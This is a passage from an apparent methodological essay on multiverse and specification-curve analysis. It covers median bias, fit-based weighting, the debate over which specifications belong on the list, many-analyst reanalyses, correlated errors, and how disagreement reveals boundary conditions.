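"Robust" may mean only that the finding rarely depends on the decisions the analyst varied, which follows almost by definition when the specifications agree. Readers often take it to mean that the finding is probably true, which requires further assumptions. Philosophers of science dispute a similar inference, from agreement among theoretical models to the truth of what they agree on. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews that dispute and focuses on whether such agreement is evidence at all.

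### Poor specifications and misleading medians

Including specifications that are not defensible can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated a study of inflammation and depression in which the true effect was 0.20, but the median estimate across the full multiverse was close to zero. In the six specifications that matched how they had generated the data, the estimates ranged only from 0.14 to 0.16, and all were significant. These estimates fell short of 0.20 because the blood markers measured inflammation imperfectly. Del Giudice and Gangestad expect some readers to feel that six specifications are too few to be credible, and urge them to resist that feeling.

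Del Giudice and Gangestad see a similar problem in a prominent analysis of real data. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski concluded from specification curves that technology use has only a very small association with teenagers' well-being. One of their questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in scores is signal and the rest is noise. But they also used more than 15,000 shortened versions of it, some with only one item. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate the reliability of a single item at 0.14, so it would typically show less than half the correlation that the full questionnaire shows.

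Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, criticize the same study for relying on the median. They simulated a treatment that has no association with the outcome among people with the same value of a control variable. The estimated effect is about 0 when the regression includes the control and about 1 when it doesn't. The median of the two is 0.5, and the joint test gave a false positive in all 100 simulated datasets. Larger samples would not help, because half the weight would still go to the regression without the control.

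Their alternative is to weight each specification $s$ by how well it fits the data:

$$w_s = \frac{e^{-\text{EBIC}_s/2}}{\sum_r e^{-\text{EBIC}_r/2}}$$

The extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC) is a score that falls as a model fits better and rises with each variable added. A model that scores 10 points lower than another gets about 148 times the weight. In the simulation, the weighted estimate was close to zero and never gave a false positive.

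A median can also hide effects that differ between outcomes. If technology use is associated with better well-being on one measure and worse on another, the median may be near zero. Semken and Rossell therefore estimate each combination of technology and outcome separately. In the teenage data, they found that the associations differed by device, gender, and whether teenagers or their parents assessed well-being. They do not claim that technology causes these differences, since sad teenagers may use it more.

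Weighting by fit cannot show which variables belong in the analysis, though. In Semken and Rossell's simulation, the treatment influences the control variable, which influences the outcome. If those links are causal, the treatment's total effect is 1, and the regression without the control estimates it correctly. Zero is correct only for the association with the control held constant, which is what they set out to estimate. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, fatigue is a consequence of depression and correlates with it at 0.65, so fit-based weights would almost certainly be larger for the specifications that control for fatigue. The six principled specifications that controlled for it had a median estimate of −0.02.

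In link prediction, changing the rule that defines an edge changes the correct answers, so a model's fit on one network is not comparable with its fit on another. In node classification, the labels stay the same, so an analyst could weight networks by their validation scores. Those weights would suit a claim about prediction, but a network that is useful for predicting job titles may still be a poor record of friendships.

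### Hundreds of millions of regressions or a few models

Analysts who include every possible model in a multiverse will include bad ones, but if they select models, they regain the freedom that a multiverse is supposed to remove. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, describe this dilemma and mostly accept the risk of including bad models. For their main topic, the generosity of welfare states, they ran 396,360,216 regressions by combining 262,143 sets of control variables with seven samples of countries, three periods, six outcome measures, four ways of adjusting for differences between countries and years, and three kinds of standard error.

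Most of the 18 explanatory variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of estimates, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. To check whether bad models had caused this instability, Ganslmeier and Vlandas kept only the best-fitting 10% of models, and separately weighted all the models by fit. Both checks gave similar results. They also found that several predictors of people's trust in institutions were stable, so their method does not always produce instability.

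Katrin Auspurg, whose rules for justified models excluded nearly all the specifications in one of their applications, disagreed. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), Auspurg argues that a few thoughtful models assess robustness better than billions of regressions, and that selecting models by fit can mislead. The fatigue example supports the second point, because a model can fit well by controlling for a consequence of the outcome. Selecting by fit may therefore keep the models that most need to be excluded.

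*Reply to Auspurg* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) reports that more than 65% of the coefficients were non-significant even among the models Auspurg accepts. It concludes that the association between union membership and social spending is not robustly positive. It adds that researchers disagree about which countries to study and how to measure democracy, so a narrow list of specifications may exclude the uncertainty the analysis is meant to reveal.

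The 65% figure is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems. A non-significant estimate can have the same sign and size as a significant one but a wider interval, which is likely when some specifications use only a few of a dataset's 33 countries. Ganslmeier and Vlandas attribute the stability of the trust results partly to a larger sample. Significant estimates in both directions are better evidence of conflict, but Ganslmeier and Vlandas reported those for the full set of models, and Auspurg disputes that set. Their restriction of the models by fit does not settle the dispute.

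Ganslmeier and Vlandas also found that the choice of sample and outcome measure changed results more than the choice of control variables did, which may be more useful for network research. Edge rules and time windows are decisions of the same kind, and analysts usually make them before they start comparing models. We don't yet know whether the same pattern holds for networks, since all four of Ganslmeier and Vlandas's topics involved ordinary regressions.

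### Who writes the list

The dispute over welfare states is partly about who decides which analyses belong on the list. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (February 2026), Jessica Hullman sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on a list of analyses more easily than on a single one. Hullman values multiverse analysis as a way to reflect on uncertainty, but warns against using it to put off hard theoretical decisions.

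The research on teenagers shows how the disagreement can continue. As Rohrer and colleagues recount, Twenge and colleagues questioned some of Orben and Przybylski's decisions and ran their own specification curve on the same three datasets. They found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Both teams ran many specifications, but neither team's choice of which to include was neutral.

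Hullman also considers what happens when anyone can give a paper to an AI agent and get a multiverse back. Producing the list of specifications faster would not make it fairer. Reviewers would have far more robustness checks but no better idea of what the variation means, and they might reject innovative work in favour of safe, incremental results.

Defenders reply that running a single analysis is also a choice, and a less visible one. *The Many Worlds of Analysis* notes that ordinary computers can now estimate 1,000 specifications in seconds, and calls thinking in terms of one estimate "anachronistic". Preregistering the list of specifications prevents an analyst from changing it after seeing the results, but does not correct a lopsided list. Readers can also do some of the selection. *Milliways* (Sarma, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for questioning whether all the options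 are equally justified, and Rohrer and colleagues describe how it lets readers examine only some of the specifications.

Independent analysts are another answer, because no one author then controls the list. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, report the largest test of this kind in the evidence considered here. For each of 100 published studies, at least five researchers reanalysed the data to test one claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The share of robust claims depended on how much agreement the definition required:

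| Reanalyses that must support the claim | Robust claims |
|---|---|
| All | 34% |
| More than 80% | 39% |
| More than 50% | 80% |

The first two figures are so close because, with exactly five analysts, one dissenter lowers agreement to 80%, which fails both the first and second definitions. The analysts had also seen the published study, which may have influenced their choices, and five analyses cannot cover all the defensible ones. Still, a reader told only that 74% of reanalyses agreed could easily overestimate how many claims held up in every reanalysis.

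### Counting agreements

Even with a fair list, the share of specifications that agree depends on what counts as a separate specification. In the six-person example, the network rule beat the feature-only baseline in four of six specifications. But the three with weighted votes gave identical predictions, so an analyst could count them once:

| Way of counting | Specifications | Wins for the network rule |
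|---|---|---|
| The original grid | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| Count the three weighted specifications once | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Count all identical sets of predictions once | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Add thresholds of three, four and six to the grid | 12 | 10 (83%) |

The share ranges from 33% to 83% without any change in the data. In the third row, the unweighted specification with a threshold of five is grouped with the weighted ones because it also labels everyone correctly. The last row adds thresholds that produce the same network as a threshold of five. Leaving out such duplicates is clearly right, but merging all specifications with identical predictions would hide that the threshold does not matter when votes are weighted.

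tpmorris, in *Many analyses*, gives three conditions for a useful sensitivity analysis. The alternatives must target the same quantity, they must be able to give different answers, and the analyst must be unsure which answer to bet on if they do. Duplicates fail the second condition, and they can be harder to spot among AI models than among thresholds. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* measures the share of 34 models that answer each question correctly, and cautions that the result depends on which models are in the panel. Related models may also make the same mistakes.

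Specifications that are not duplicates can still share most of their sampling error. If $n$ estimates each have a standard error of $\sigma$ and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 72 networks and a correlation of 0.75, the error of the average is 0.87σ, only 13% smaller than the error from one network. If the 72 estimates were independent, averaging them would reduce the error by 88%. Running thousands more networks on the same test nodes would barely help, because the error they share does not shrink as networks are added.

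The share of specifications that agree is also not the probability that a claim is true. The 65 wins in 72 networks would imply a 90% probability only if exactly one network were right, each were equally likely to be the right one, and sampling error were negligible. Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake an "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of how researchers present multiverse results. The survey recommends treating every result that occurs as possible, however rare.

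This alternative is demanding, as a simulated multiverse in *Visualizing vastness* shows. Of its 1,024 specifications, 42% gave a significant positive effect, 57% gave no significant effect and 1% gave a significant negative one. A reader has to take the negative effect seriously unless they have a good reason, other than rarity, to reject the specifications that produced it.

### Errors that every specification shares

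Agreement is most convincing when the specifications are unlikely to make the same mistake. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objects to an argument that agreement among models confirms their shared result, because the argument relies on a kind of independence that cannot be achieved. The objection has some force for a multiverse, because every specification starts from the same records.

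Specifications can agree because they share a flaw in the data. If colleagues talk mostly in person, every network built from their emails will be missing those ties, whatever the threshold or weighting. In the Elliptic data, the features include totals that cover the period after the test. An analyst could vary the edges, filters and GNNs, and all the scores could still benefit from that leak. Agreement among those scores would not show how well the models detect fraud in new transactions.

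Rohrer and colleagues compare a multiverse to the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. That formula omits measurement error, nonresponse, and other problems, so it is a useful baseline but at best a lower limit on the uncertainty. The spread of results in a multiverse is a similar lower limit, because it reflects only the decisions that the analyst thought to vary.

Agreement can still answer a specific objection. If a critic says that a GNN performs better only because of the five-message threshold, and it also performs better at thresholds from one to twenty, the objection fails. Answering an objection about leaked features requires recomputing the features, and answering one about missing ties requires another data source, such as a survey. A few specifications chosen to test known objections can therefore be more useful than many that vary minor settings.

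### What disagreement can show

Some disagreement between specifications is noise. But because specifications share data, an analyst can often estimate the difference between two results more precisely than either result. If two estimates each have standard error σ and their correlation is 0.75, the standard error of their difference is 0.71σ, half what it would be if they were independent. A disagreement of a given size is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference when specifications overlap, even though the overlap makes agreement weaker evidence. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" that, unlike a count of significant results, measures how far the quantities estimated by the alternative regressions differ from the one estimated by the main regression, taking both sampling error and correlation into account.

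Other disagreements arise because some specifications have less data, as in the classroom study. Once an analyst has ruled out both explanations, the multiverse can help find which decision caused the disagreement. Ganslmeier and Vlandas draw a model at random, change one decision, and record whether the estimate switches between significantly positive, significantly negative and non-significant, repeating this 50,000 times for each variable. In *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, they say that their results do not mean that nothing is robust, and present the method as a way to learn where findings are less stable and why. An analyst can use the multiverse this way without interpreting the share of specifications that agree.

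The decisive choice may be a boundary condition, meaning a limit on when the finding holds. Suppose a GNN beats the feature-only baseline at every threshold above five messages and loses at every lower one. Perhaps only strong ties carry information about the labels. If so, weak ties should often join people with different labels, which the analyst can test in another office. If the GNN instead wins at thresholds of four, six and nine but loses at five, seven and eight, with gaps too large to be noise, the pattern is much harder to explain. Until someone finds an explanation and confirms it on new data, the claim that the GNN is better is fragile.
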